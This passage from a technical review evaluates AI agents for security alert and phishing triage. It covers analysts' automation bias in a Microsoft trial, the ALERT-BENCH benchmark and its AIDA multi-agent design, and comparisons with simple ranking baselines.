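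The accuracy figures also need careful interpretation. In the scenario with a perfect agent, precision rises from 42% to 100%, but under this protocol an analyst can only raise a false alarm by confirming one of the agent's, and the perfect agent raised none. With the planted errors, precision is 88% and recall is 70%, compared with 79% in the Control group. After adjustment for the analysts' experience, the drop in recall shrinks to 4 percentage points and is not statistically significant (p = 0.497). Bono takes this to suggest that the productivity gains have "no protection costs".

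A difference that is not significant may still be real, especially in a small trial. Working back from the p-value gives a 95% confidence interval from roughly 15 points worse to 8 points better. The trial was much too small to determine whether recall would stay within about three points of manual work, which was one of its research questions.

The published table of times labels the time per email in seconds, but the unit must be minutes. It lists 2.8 for a malicious email and 1.8 for a harmless one in the Aware group, and two seconds is too short to examine an email and its attachments. Five malicious emails at 2.8 and twenty harmless ones at 1.8 also add up to 50, close to the table's 50.5 for the full queue. The Control group took 1.9 minutes per malicious email and 2.4 per harmless one. Aware analysts therefore spent about 50% longer on each malicious email than Control analysts did,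 but their total time was not significantly different.

### What analysts did when the agent was wrong

The Control group never saw the verdicts, so its figures show how often people reached the same answer on their own.

| Agent's verdict | Analyst's answer | Aware | Control | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Benign, correct | Benign | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
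| Malicious, false | Malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Benign, false | Benign | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

When the AI wrongly labeled an attack benign, about 26 of the 56 analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack (46%), compared with about 9 of 52 in the Control group (17%). Analysts who saw the AI's verdicts were not significantly more likely to accept a false malicious verdict, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 13 percentage points lower to 25 points higher, which is too wide to rule out an effect. Each analyst encountered only one planted error of each kind.

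Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp malicious verdicts, and the scores support this. An analyst who copied all 25 verdicts without opening an email would have earned 35 of 40 points. The Aware group averaged about 33, calculated from the published rates, so its members must have overruled the agent fairly often, even though doing so lowered their scores.

The result for benign verdicts looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or the absence of an alarm, without enough checking. Researchers distinguish errors of commission, where people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Accepting a false benign verdict is closer to an error of omission.

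However, the analysts may have read the emails about as well as the Control group and simply demanded more evidence before calling one malicious. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities with the measure

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of attacks that people call malicious, F is the share of harmless emails they call malicious, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. For emails with a benign verdict, the Control group's H was 0.83 and its F was 0.35, which gives a d′ of 1.34. The Aware group's values were 0.54 and 0.14, which gives 1.18. So the Aware analysts were nearly as good at telling attacks from harmless mail, but they set a much higher bar for calling something an attack.

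The pay scheme encouraged that. It gave four points for an attack and one for a harmless email, so by the escalation rule described earlier, analysts should answer "malicious" when the chance of an attack was above 20%. A random email from the queue had exactly a 20% chance of being an attack, while one with a benign verdict started at 5%. Analysts who wanted the most points were therefore right to require stronger evidence before calling an email with a benign verdict malicious. In a SOC where a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the same reluctance would be a serious mistake.

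The order of the queue may also have contributed to the difference. After the first five emails, only one in twenty of those the Aware group saw was an attack, while attacks averaged one in five throughout the Control group's queue. The Blind group had the sorted queue without verdicts, so its miss rate on the planted errors would show how much of the difference came from the order, but Bono does not report that rate.

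### Whether people should read what the agent closes

Bono infers that analysts gain little by reviewing emails the agent judges benign, since they are likely to agree with it anyway. But even the analysts who saw the agent's false verdicts caught more than half of the attacks it had judged benign. And if analysts agree because they can see the verdict, a SOC can hide it from them.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reported emails, 120 of them malicious, an agent with 80% precision and recall flags 120 emails, of which 96 are attacks and 24 are harmless. It judges the other 880 benign, but 24 of them are attacks. The table applies the trial's error rates and times to those 880, using the Control group's figures for reviewers who do not see the verdict.

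| Review of the 880 emails judged benign | No review | Verdict visible | Verdict hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks found, out of 24 | 0 | 13 | 20 |
| Harmless emails called malicious | 0 | 120 | 300 |
| Analyst hours | 0 | 26 | 35 |

Reviewing these emails is slow whether or not analysts see the AI's verdict, taking about two hours per attack found. When the verdict is hidden, analysts find seven more attacks but spend nine more hours and, as the main drawback, raise 180 more false alarms. Leaving analysts' time aside, review with the verdict visible is worthwhile if a miss is more than about nine times as bad as a false alarm. Hiding the verdict as well is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 26 times as bad. The trial's scoring treats a miss as four times as bad, which implies that the SOC should close all 880 emails unread. If a miss were 100 times as bad, analysts should read them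 without the verdict. The trial therefore supports the resolve-benign protocol only where a missed phishing email does fairly little harm.

The protocol keeps the review of flagged emails. Analysts would spend about six hours on the 120 flagged emails and reject 11 of the 24 false alarms, but also 12 of the 96 attacks. If a missed attack is worse than a false alarm, this review does more harm than good, at least when the remedy is as mild as moving an email to quarantine. Rejecting the 11 false alarms matters far more when the remedy could stop a business from working. The reviewers would approve 88% of correct malicious verdicts and 54% of false ones, close to the 90% and 50% in the earlier example of confirmation.

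These numbers rest on a small sample, because only ten of the corpus's 11 malicious emails served as planted misses. The real agent had recognised every one, so each contained enough evidence to identify it. Attacks that an agent really misses are probably harder for people too, and the agent's explanation would be written about that email instead of borrowed from another, which may make it more convincing. Reviewers would then recover fewer than 13 or 20 of the 24. Bono excluded 13 responses that scored below 40%, which he says did not affect the results qualitatively.

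The analysts came from outside Microsoft and knew nothing about its staff, suppliers or usual mail. An in-house team working without the verdict might raise far fewer than 300 false alarms, so the table may overstate the drawback of reviewing alerts this way.

### The Cloud Security Alliance benchmark

The other large experiment is *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a benchmark from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. It randomly assigned 148 people with experience in SOCs or incident response to work either with Dropzone AI, a commercial tool that investigates alerts, or by hand with Amazon's and Microsoft's standard security consoles. Everyone investigated the same two alerts, one about access to an Amazon storage bucket and one about failed logins to Microsoft Entra, a service that manages user accounts. In the headline results, people with the AI were 22–29% more accurate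 and 45–61% faster.

A participant was accurate if they correctly decided whether the case needed further action. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025) gives accuracy of 97% with the AI and 68% without it for the storage alert, and 85% and 63% for the logins, which are gains of 29 and 22 percentage points. A press release from the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) swaps the two gains. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives 86% and 81% for the manual group, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 points. The first set matches the headline and is probably correct.

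Neither the article nor the press release mentions any case in which the AI was wrong. If the AI was right about both alerts, a participant who copied its conclusions would have scored 100%, close to the AI group's 97% on the first alert. The benchmark is decent evidence that people reach a correct answer sooner when a tool has already found it, but it cannot show whether they would have noticed a mistake by the AI.

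The experiment also did not test the closing of benign alerts. Dropzone AI describes both cases as tier-2 investigations that had already passed initial triage, whereas the automatic closure the company promotes in the same article applies to tier-1 alerts.

Virtualization Review treats the participants' confidence as a sign that they did not over-rely on the AI. Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. But by the alliance's own figures, the manual group answered wrongly about a third of the time, so confidence was a poor indicator of who was right. Over-reliance would show in how participants responded when the AI's advice was wrong.

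The claims about fatigue are weaker still. The alliance scored each investigation against seven steps that experts considered necessary. Completeness fell by 29% from the first alert to the second in the manual group and by 16% in the AI group. The manual group's descriptions of its steps became 27% shorter, while the AI group's grew by 7%. But two alerts are too few to show much about fatigue, and because the alerts differed, the second may have been harder to document by hand.

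Dropzone AI, a corporate member of the Cloud Security Alliance, supported the project. The alliance states that its own research analysts did the analysis and that the company had no influence on the content.

### The style of the explanation

If an agent's explanation helps analysts spot its mistakes, a SOC might not need to hide the verdict. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four ways of presenting an AI recommendation on a security alert. One showed only a confidence bar, and another gave two or three sentences of reasoning. A counterfactual style described what would have changed the recommendation, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats. A hybrid combined the confidence bar with reasoning that users could open.

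Twelve security analysts and twelve graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts, four in each style. Workload is a self-rating from 0 to 100.

| Style | Accuracy | Seconds per alert | Workload | Changed their first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 | 37.5 | 12% |
| Written reasoning | 71% | 16.7 | 42.1 | 18% |
| Counterfactual | 78% | 21.2 | 58.3 | 19% |
| Hybrid | 82% | 19.1 | 49.6 | 23% |

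Written reasoning was the fastest to use, but novices sometimes accepted it without question. The Microsoft agent explains its verdicts this way. Its sample explanation for a harmless email lists everything the agent checked for and failed to find, which a hurried reader could easily take as proof that the email is harmless. Nobody has tested whether a counterfactual explanation would have helped the Aware group catch more of the planted misses.

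Rajhans does not say how often the AI was wrong, and no group worked without its advice, so an accuracy of 82% could be better or worse than that of unaided analysts or the AI alone. Rajhans counts every change of mind, including changes from a right answer to a wrong one, and measures trust by questionnaire. With 96 judgements per style, the ranking is tentative, as Rajhans acknowledges. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

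### When attacks are rare

In the worked example, one in 37 of the emails judged benign is an attack. The Control group's 17% miss rate comes from queues in which one in five emails was an attack. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate in a simulated baggage check rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too.

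Part of the cause is a shift in the threshold, like the one in the Aware group. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how people searching for rare targets become more willing to answer that nothing is there, so they find fewer targets and raise fewer false alarms. They also answer faster and look at fewer objects. If only the threshold had changed, different instructions or incentives would easily correct it, but an analyst who never opened the relevant log cannot recognise what was in it.

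Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, looked for the same effect in email security. Participants in a simulated clerical job handled 300 emails containing sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the emails, and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%. Accuracy fell with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate reduced accuracy by about the same amount. Sawyer and Hancock call the consequence a prevalence paradox, because as automation removes more attacks, the person it protects becomes more likely to miss the remaining ones. They also consider whether an attacker could cause this deliberately.

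Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019) reports a sample of only 33 students. At a rate of 1%, each participant encountered three attacks, so the key condition involved only about 33 attacks in total if the groups were equal in size. The result is credible mainly because it agrees with many studies of visual search.

A heavier workload may add to the problem. Sarno and Neider (2021) found in *So Many Phish, So Little Time* that a high email load and a low share of phishing can influence how people classify emails. Detection was close to chance in all their experiments, yet participants were overconfident and rated the task as easy. Sarno (2020) reports in *Does One Bad Phish Spoil the Whole Email Load?* that tips embedded in the task can improve performance.

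The figure of 20 recovered attacks is therefore optimistic. Miss rates of 40% or more are common when untrained observers search for targets that appear 10% of the time or less, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. If reviewers who do not see the verdict also missed 40%, they would recover about 14 of the 24 attacks, hardly more than reviewers who see it. The advantage of hiding the verdict could mostly disappear when reviewers check real closed emails.

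Attacks can be far rarer among security alerts than phishing is among emails. No experiment has tested a rate close to the one in the earlier calculation, where one closed alert in 330,000 came from an attack. At that rate, a reviewer who spent 2.4 minutes on each alert would work for about seven years between attacks.

Reviewers of flagged emails may face the opposite problem. *You shall not pass*, a study of identity document checks, found that people made more errors on whichever kind of case was rarer, even when the split was only 80 to 20. Four in five of Microsoft's flagged emails were attacks, and analysts who saw the AI's verdicts accepted the wrong "malicious" verdict on 54% of the rarer, harmless ones. A SOC that sends analysts only very accurate malicious verdicts may train them to approve whatever they are sent.

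The effect can also go the other way. In some laboratory tasks, people who receive no feedback start to count doubtful cases as targets when real targets become rare. Analysts seldom learn whether an alert they closed was an attack, so some may do the same and escalate too many alerts.

### Remedies for missed attacks

One option is to change the rewards. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately under unequal rewards than under equal ones, although rarity still influenced them more than reward did. The Microsoft trial awarded four points for an attack, which probably had some of this effect. A SOC that measures its analysts by how many alerts they close creates the opposite incentive.

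Many organisations already send staff fake phishing emails, and a SOC could similarly plant fake attacks among the alerts that analysts review. Evidence from other fields on whether this improves detection is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that one group of researchers tried seven ways to improve the detection of rare targets, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also raised the number of false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases did not improve sensitivity over a second screening of each case. Planted cases also take up reviewing time, but a SOC can use them to estimate roughly how many attacks its reviewers miss.

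A different remedy is to have analysts record their own answer before they see the AI's. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) conclude from earlier studies that people rely on an AI more when its recommendation comes first. Letting them form a hypothesis and then check it against the AI can lead to more appropriate reliance and more accurate decisions. Those studies come from other fields, and no comparable trial with SOC analysts has appeared. The Control group's lower miss rate supports this remedy only indirectly, because those analysts never saw the agent's answer.

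Having analysts decide before they see the verdict also takes as long as reviewing without it, and disagreements still have to be resolved. In the worked example, analysts would label about 320 of the 880 benign-verdict emails malicious, and 20 of these would be attacks. If each analyst then saw the agent's verdict and could change the answer, switching to benign would be right about 94% of the time. Analysts would soon learn to switch, and the attacks they had found would be closed again. Sending the 320 emails to a second analyst who sees neither answer would avoid this but take about 13 more hours.

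An AI can also help without giving a verdict first. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an assistant that researchers built while working inside a SOC. They limited it to gathering evidence from several systems and drafting reports, because final decisions depended on analysts' knowledge of the organisation. Experienced analysts had access to it for the last four months of the study, after being told to treat its output as support for a decision and not as an authority. Use was voluntary, so differences between users and non-users could reflect who chose the tool rather than the tool's effect. The design is still attractive because collecting evidence is the repetitive part of triage. However, an assistant could steer an analyst towards a conclusion by leaving out evidence.

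### Whether experts are less susceptible

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias found in experiments may come from participants with no incentive to check the answer. They count nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Of those that found it, five used online crowd workers, who judged matters such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts, but on tasks unlike their own work. Three gave experts a realistic task and found much weaker evidence of bias. These groups add up to ten, not nine, so the tally is approximate. The four studies that did not find the bias all had experts doing work that suited their field.

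*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public in nine countries. Respondents identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then revise their answer. The cadets showed less automation bias than the public. Their training may be the reason, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it, and the cadets were volunteers from one introductory course. Since everyone answered before seeing the advice, the study does not show whether answering first helps.

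The Microsoft trial fits this pattern only partly. Its participants were security analysts doing a familiar kind of task for money, yet a false benign verdict raised their miss rate by 29 percentage points. On false malicious verdicts, they behaved much like the Control group. One explanation for the extra misses is that the incentive was wrong, since the analysts had no stake in Microsoft's security and their pay rewarded speed. An analyst who will have to deal with the intrusion may check more carefully, but an analyst at the end of a night shift may check less carefully than someone competing for $85 in a session of under an hour.

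None of these experiments followed analysts long enough to see whether they check less as they get used to an agent. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that people make significantly more errors of this kind when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. A better agent also leaves fewer attacks among the alerts it closes, which makes the remaining attacks harder for a reviewer to spot. A miss rate measured with an agent that is wrong about one attack in five may therefore underestimate the rate for an agent that is wrong about one in a hundred.

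## Benchmarks of AI triage working alone

A triage benchmark can measure, without analysts, how often an agent misses attacks. The agent judges alerts whose correct verdicts are known but hidden from it. In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, in which the agent also has to find its own evidence. Five common agent designs each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts, while the researchers' own design, AIDA, missed 3.1%. However, nearly all the attack alerts came from two kinds of web scanning, and a rule based only on alert type would have done slightly better than AIDA.

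### How ALERT-BENCH works

Tsegai and colleagues used a public set of recordings from the Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT), which simulated a small company's network, attacked it and listed which logged events belonged to the attack. They replayed four days of one recording, in order, through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, whose detection rules raised alerts as they would on live data. They labelled an alert as an attack if it matched an event on AIT's list, and as harmless otherwise.

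The agent receives one alert and a few search tools. It can search the logs for a user or an address, count alerts, look for spikes, check which computer an identifier belongs to, and list related alerts by rule, computer and time. It then closes or escalates the alert and gives a reason.

Of the 1,247 alerts in the test, 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless, mostly successful mail logins and routine notices from a network monitor. Every design ran on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

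| Design | How it works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then gives a verdict | 40.4% |
| ReAct | Makes up to five searches, choosing each in light of the last result | about 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 54.2% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | about 51% |
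| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check its verdict | 70.2% |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the published totals. Chain-of-Verification used more than six times as many tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) as Direct-Prompt but missed far more attack alerts.

An analyst can still notice an attack when the AI misses some of its alerts. Direct-Prompt escalated 86 of the 126 alerts from a search for hidden folders on a web server, so an analyst would have had 86 chances to notice it. The miss rate matters more for an attack that raises only one or two alerts, because closing those hides the attack completely.

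The designs often missed different attack alerts. A SOC that ran all five and escalated an alert whenever any of them did would catch 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), but it would also escalate 143 harmless ones and pay for five investigations of each alert.

### Three ways the agents went wrong

Tsegai and colleagues analysed the records of all 6,235 investigations and found that the agents often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. ReAct closed 30.3% of attack alerts when its searches returned at least one record and 98.6% when they returned nothing.

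A search may find nothing because the agent searched for the wrong thing. For example, a scanner that guesses folder names may request each name only once, so a search for one of those names finds only the original alert. Across the five designs, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those alerts (18.4%) came from the attack, compared with 18.0% of alerts in the whole benchmark. Closing an alert after an empty search was therefore no safer than closing one at random. The problem would be hard to notice where attacks are rare.

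Two of the designs, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, review their own verdicts, and the review made both designs' results worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 right ones to wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent found no new records and only reinterpreted the ones it already had.

Self-Refine mostly changed closures to escalations, and its false alarms rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification's review erred in the opposite direction and did more harm, because it cut the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67.

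ReAct and three other designs also gathered less evidence before closing an alert than before escalating one, although a closed alert may get no further review. ReAct averaged 0.92 searches that returned records before closing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. Part of this gap may be because there is less to find around a harmless alert, but none of the designs required a fuller search before closing.

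### A proposal, a challenger and a judge

AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) addresses these failures by dividing the work into four roles. Separate calls to a language model fill three of them, and the fourth, the Executor, is ordinary software. An investigation runs as follows:

1. The Strategist decides what evidence it needs. The Executor runs the searches and adds the results to a ledger, a record that no role can overwrite. The ledger distinguishes a search that found nothing from one that failed to run.
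2. After at most five searches, the Strategist must commit to a verdict and cite the evidence for it.
3. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for gaps that could change it.
4. The Judge weighs both sides against the evidence. It then closes the alert, escalates it, or orders another round of searches and specifies what is missing. After three rounds it must decide.

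Escalating an alert requires concrete evidence of an attack. Closing one requires either evidence that the activity was legitimate or a search thorough enough to justify closure, and finding nothing is not enough on its own.

In one investigation, a user had logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes. The Strategist proposed escalating the alert, with a stated confidence of 0.95, because the logins were too close together for a person to have typed them. The Adversary objected that every login had succeeded and had come from the same internal address, as happens when a mail program keeps reconnecting. The Judge accepted this objection and correctly closed the alert.

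AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 230 alerts (18.4% of all alerts), of which 12 were harmless. It made about twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. An investigation took 12.7 seconds on average and cost about $0.11, compared with less than $0.02 for Direct-Prompt.

The Adversary and the Judge contributed less to the results than the design suggests. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times and was right every time, but all 31 cases were harmless alerts that the Strategist would have escalated. The Judge never stopped the Strategist from closing an attack alert. It also never ordered a second round of searches in any investigation with GPT-4.1.

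The researchers removed roles one at a time and repeated the test on 300 of the alerts. The counts in this table are calculated from the published rates.

| Version | Attack alerts missed, out of 54 | Harmless alerts escalated, out of 246 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 15,383 |
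| All three | 4 | 1 | 36,988 |

The full design escalated fewer harmless alerts than the Strategist alone but missed just as many attack alerts. Fewer false alarms would still be valuable where attacks are rare, since five in 246 harmless alerts correspond to about 200 in 10,000, and one corresponds to about 40. However, the counts were so small that the researchers could statistically establish only the benefit of having a Judge. These figures give a SOC worried mainly about misses no reason to add the Adversary.

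The low miss rate must therefore come mostly from the Strategist, whose instructions probably matter a great deal. According to these instructions, a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, and in a scanning alert the web request itself is often the only sign of an attack, so the absence of other evidence does not make the alert harmless. The advice about scanning alerts is sound, but it also describes most of the attacks in this benchmark, and the researchers had adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. No version in the table omits the advice, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

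The Adversary and the Judge also see only the evidence that the Strategist chose to collect. AIDA missed one attack alert in a second AIT scenario. The Strategist had searched for a web address that the attacker requested only once, and the search returned only the original alert. All three roles then agreed to close the alert, which is the same mistake the simpler agents made.

### One attack in 10,000 alerts

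In the benchmark, 95% of the alerts AIDA escalated came from the attack. That share would be much lower where attacks are rare. AIDA wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, or 1.2%. If a SOC received 10,000 alerts a day and only one came from an attack, the same rate would produce about 120 false alarms a day, and nearly all escalations would be harmless. At 15 minutes each, they would take analysts about 30 hours, or almost four eight-hour shifts.

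The investigations would cost about $1,100 a day, or $400,000 a year, at the price the researchers paid for GPT-4.1. Most of that money would go toward investigating alerts that a much cheaper filter could probably close.

The number of false alarms depends on the kinds of harmless alerts a SOC receives. Four detection rules raised 98% of the harmless alerts in the benchmark, and a real company's alerts are likely to be more varied. In the second AIT scenario, AIDA wrongly escalated 2 of 317 harmless alerts. At that rate, there would be about 60 false alarms a day instead of 117.

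With a miss rate of 3.1%, AIDA would miss one attack about every 32 days. This estimate is much less reliable than the one for false alarms, because it assumes real intrusions are as easy to recognise as the attacks in the benchmark.

### Why rare intrusions may be harder to catch

Two of Wazuh's rules, both for failed web requests, raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that escalated alerts from those two rules and closed everything else would have caught 220 attack alerts with no false alarms, while AIDA caught 218 with 12 false alarms. An agent could therefore score well on this benchmark without being able to tell an attack from similar legitimate activity. The filter would be useless on most real networks, where broken links and faulty programs also cause failed requests.

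AIDA missed four of the other five attack alerts: all three from a scan for network services and one of the two from an attacker gaining administrator rights. Three of AIDA's seven misses were hard for any agent to judge, because their log lines were identical to harmless ones apart from the time and a process number. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but if real intrusions looked like these, AIDA would miss most of them rather than one in 32.

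The 220 scanning alerts all come from one simulated attack on one company, so an agent that recognises one will probably recognise many others, and they can't be counted as 220 separate tests. The second scenario included a wider range of attacks, such as password cracking and data theft, but only 20 attack alerts. AIDA missed one of these, so the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate is about 1% to 24%, even if the alerts are treated as independent.

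To settle the question, a benchmark would need many different intrusions, each raising only a few alerts, among the ordinary activity of several organisations. An agent would have to catch all of 59 independent intrusions to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of them.

### A baseline without a language model

Uetz and colleagues included the same AIT scenario in their tests of risk-based alerting, which ranks alerts by simple signals. Sorting the Wazuh alerts by severity alone scored 0.99, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The scenario's main attacks were also easy to find by volume alone, because the scans set off alerts in bursts. Counting how many alerts the same computer raised at about the same time scored 1.00 after rounding. A ranking that treated rare types of alert as suspicious scored close to zero, because the attack's alerts were so common.

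Alerts from the network monitor Suricata are a harder test. It raised 9,186 in the same scenario, and only 44 came from the attack. Analysts who read the top tenth of the list would see about 29 of the 44 if it were sorted by severity, and 43 if it were sorted by the five combined signals. In an eight-day intrusion on a different simulated network, the top tenth contained about eight of the 51 attack alerts when sorted by severity alone, and 50 when sorted by the combined signals. Uetz and colleagues set the weight of each signal using the other datasets, so the ranking was not tuned to the data it was tested on.

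Ranking also takes very little computing time. At the speed Uetz and colleagues measured on a desktop computer, ranking 10,000 alerts would take about 24 seconds, compared with about 35 hours for AIDA if it handled them one at a time.

However, a ranking does not specify which alerts to close. The top tenth of 10,000 alerts is 1,000, about eight times as many as AIDA would escalate. The best version of the ranking also uses alerts that arrive after the one being ranked, which delays the result by about half an hour. Attackers who spread their steps over several days could avoid causing a burst of alerts.

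A SOC could combine the two by ranking all its alerts and giving only the top tenth to an agent, which would cut AIDA's bill from about $1,100 a day to $110. The agent would miss any attack ranked lower. Tsegai and colleagues compared AIDA only with other language-model agents, so it is unclear how much AIDA adds to a good ranking. Uetz and colleagues argue that anyone proposing a more expensive method should first show that it beats theirs by enough to justify the cost.

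### Alerts from working SOCs

Simulated networks make it easy to know which alerts are attacks, but they leave out most of what makes a company's alerts hard to judge. *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) used real alerts from a large company's SOC. Chen and Long work for the Chinese technology company Baidu.

In REFINE, an agent follows a written guide to one type of alert. The system drafts the guide from 100 past alerts and the analysts' decisions on them, then repeatedly tests and revises it. It accepts a guide only if the agent misses none of the attacks among those 100 alerts. Of the guides that pass, it chooses the one that gives the most accurate verdicts. If no guide passes, people continue to triage that type of alert.

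Chen and colleagues then tested the guides with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 150 later alerts of each type. The results are averages over three runs. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Type of alert | Later alerts that analysts escalated | Share of these the agent missed | Share of harmless alerts the agent closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 0% | 34% |
| Suspicious processes on a computer | 60 | 19.3% | 76% |
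| Theft of stored login credentials | 19 | 0% | 47% |
| Communication with an attacker's server | 5 | 0% | 98% |

A guide that missed no attacks among past alerts could therefore miss nearly a fifth of later ones. The zero in the last row is based on only five alerts, so the true miss rate could still be 40%. For phishing, the agent avoided misses partly by escalating two-thirds of the harmless alerts, which leaves analysts with much of their original workload.

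The no-miss requirement did seem to shift mistakes away from missed attacks. A rival method that also learned from past decisions but lacked this requirement missed 42% of the later attacks in the suspicious-process group. The same model with no guide missed 23%.

This test treats the analysts' past decisions as the correct answers, so an agent that repeats an analyst's mistaken closure gets credit for it. The zeros therefore mean only that the agent escalated everything the analysts had escalated.

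*CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) describes another system that divides triage among several agents, and tests it on investigations from companies' SOCs. Four of the seven authors work for Fluency Security, a vendor. The system sends each alert to agents that specialise in particular kinds of activity, such as unusual logins or new user accounts, and escalates it if any of them finds grounds to do so. Its false-positive rate was 14.2%, compared with 24.9% for a single agent with the same tools. However, it took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for the single agent, and used nearly six times as many tokens.

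Even the lower rate would produce about 1,400 false alarms in 10,000 alerts. CORTEX and AIDA were tested on different alerts, so the rates do not show that AIDA is better. CORTEX's false-positive rate is also hard to interpret because Wei and colleagues define it in terms of incorrect "non-actionable" verdicts, which would normally be misses. The paper gives no separate miss rate and does not name the language model in its main text, so it is weak evidence for letting an agent close alerts on its own. Attackers can also place misleading text in the data that an agent reads, a risk known as prompt injection, which Wei and colleagues list among CORTEX's limitations.

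### Newer and larger models

GPT-4.1 was about 18 months old when ALERT-BENCH appeared, so newer models may make some of these mistakes less often. Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA with five open-weight models on the same 300 alerts used to test its roles. Qwen3.5, with 9 billion parameters, made the same number of each kind of mistake as GPT-4.1. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion, missed 24% of the attack alerts, and GPT-OSS, with 120 billion, missed 39%. Gemma4 missed none but wrongly escalated about 31 of the 246 harmless alerts, or 13%. A SOC therefore can't judge a model's triage ability by its size or assume that one model's results will hold for another, even with the same instructions and tools.

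Further rounds of investigation helped some models more than others. They corrected seven of GPT-OSS's verdicts without making any correct ones wrong, but with the smallest version of Llama, they corrected 18 and made 33 correct ones wrong.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on SIABench, a benchmark with 135 alert-triage scenarios and 229 questions about 25 larger incidents. The incidents come from public exercises for training junior analysts, which the models may have seen during their own training. The researchers therefore reworded the descriptions and renamed the files, and also tested the models on exercises published after the models' training ended.

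Jajodia and colleagues report that recent models clearly outperformed earlier ones on SIABench, especially on complex tasks, but that all had considerable room for improvement. However, SIABench supplies the relevant recording of network traffic with each alert, so, as Tsegai and colleagues point out, the agent does not have to decide what to retrieve from the surrounding logs. The agents in ALERT-BENCH often failed at that step, so progress on SIABench does not show that newer models have overcome the problem of empty searches.

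In *CTO*, a paper from the vendor Alias Robotics, Mayoral-Vilches (2026) presents alias3-micro, a small security model that runs on a single workstation. One of the paper's tests is an "AIT alert queue", which, judging by its name, draws on the same family of recordings as ALERT-BENCH. The models tested found only 4.8% to 7.8% of the labelled groups of attack alerts. They ranged in size from about 4 billion parameters (alias3-micro and Qwen3.5-4B) to 800 billion (alias3-max). This 200-fold difference changed the result by at most three percentage points, which suggests that the limit was how the test presented the alerts, not the models' ability. The test counts groups instead of single alerts, so its figures are not comparable with ALERT-BENCH's miss rates.

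In the same paper, another simple check nearly matched a model. In a test on 1,000 emails, checking each message's domain and hosting caught 83.8% of phishing with a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. The paper's combination of a fast classifier and a language model caught 92.6%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.8%. If 120 of 1,000 emails are phishing, the combined system would catch about 11 more of them than the simple check and raise about 58 more false alarms.

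Mayoral-Vilches had models search logs to answer specific questions about an incident, and larger models did much better. The share of correct answers rose from 30% with Qwen3.5-4B to 73% with alias3-max. When he removed the tables that summarised the alerts and incidents, the shares fell to 11% and 39%. Even the largest model in this test depended heavily on someone having already gathered the relevant events.

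## What unexamined alerts contain: audit samples and measurements from logs

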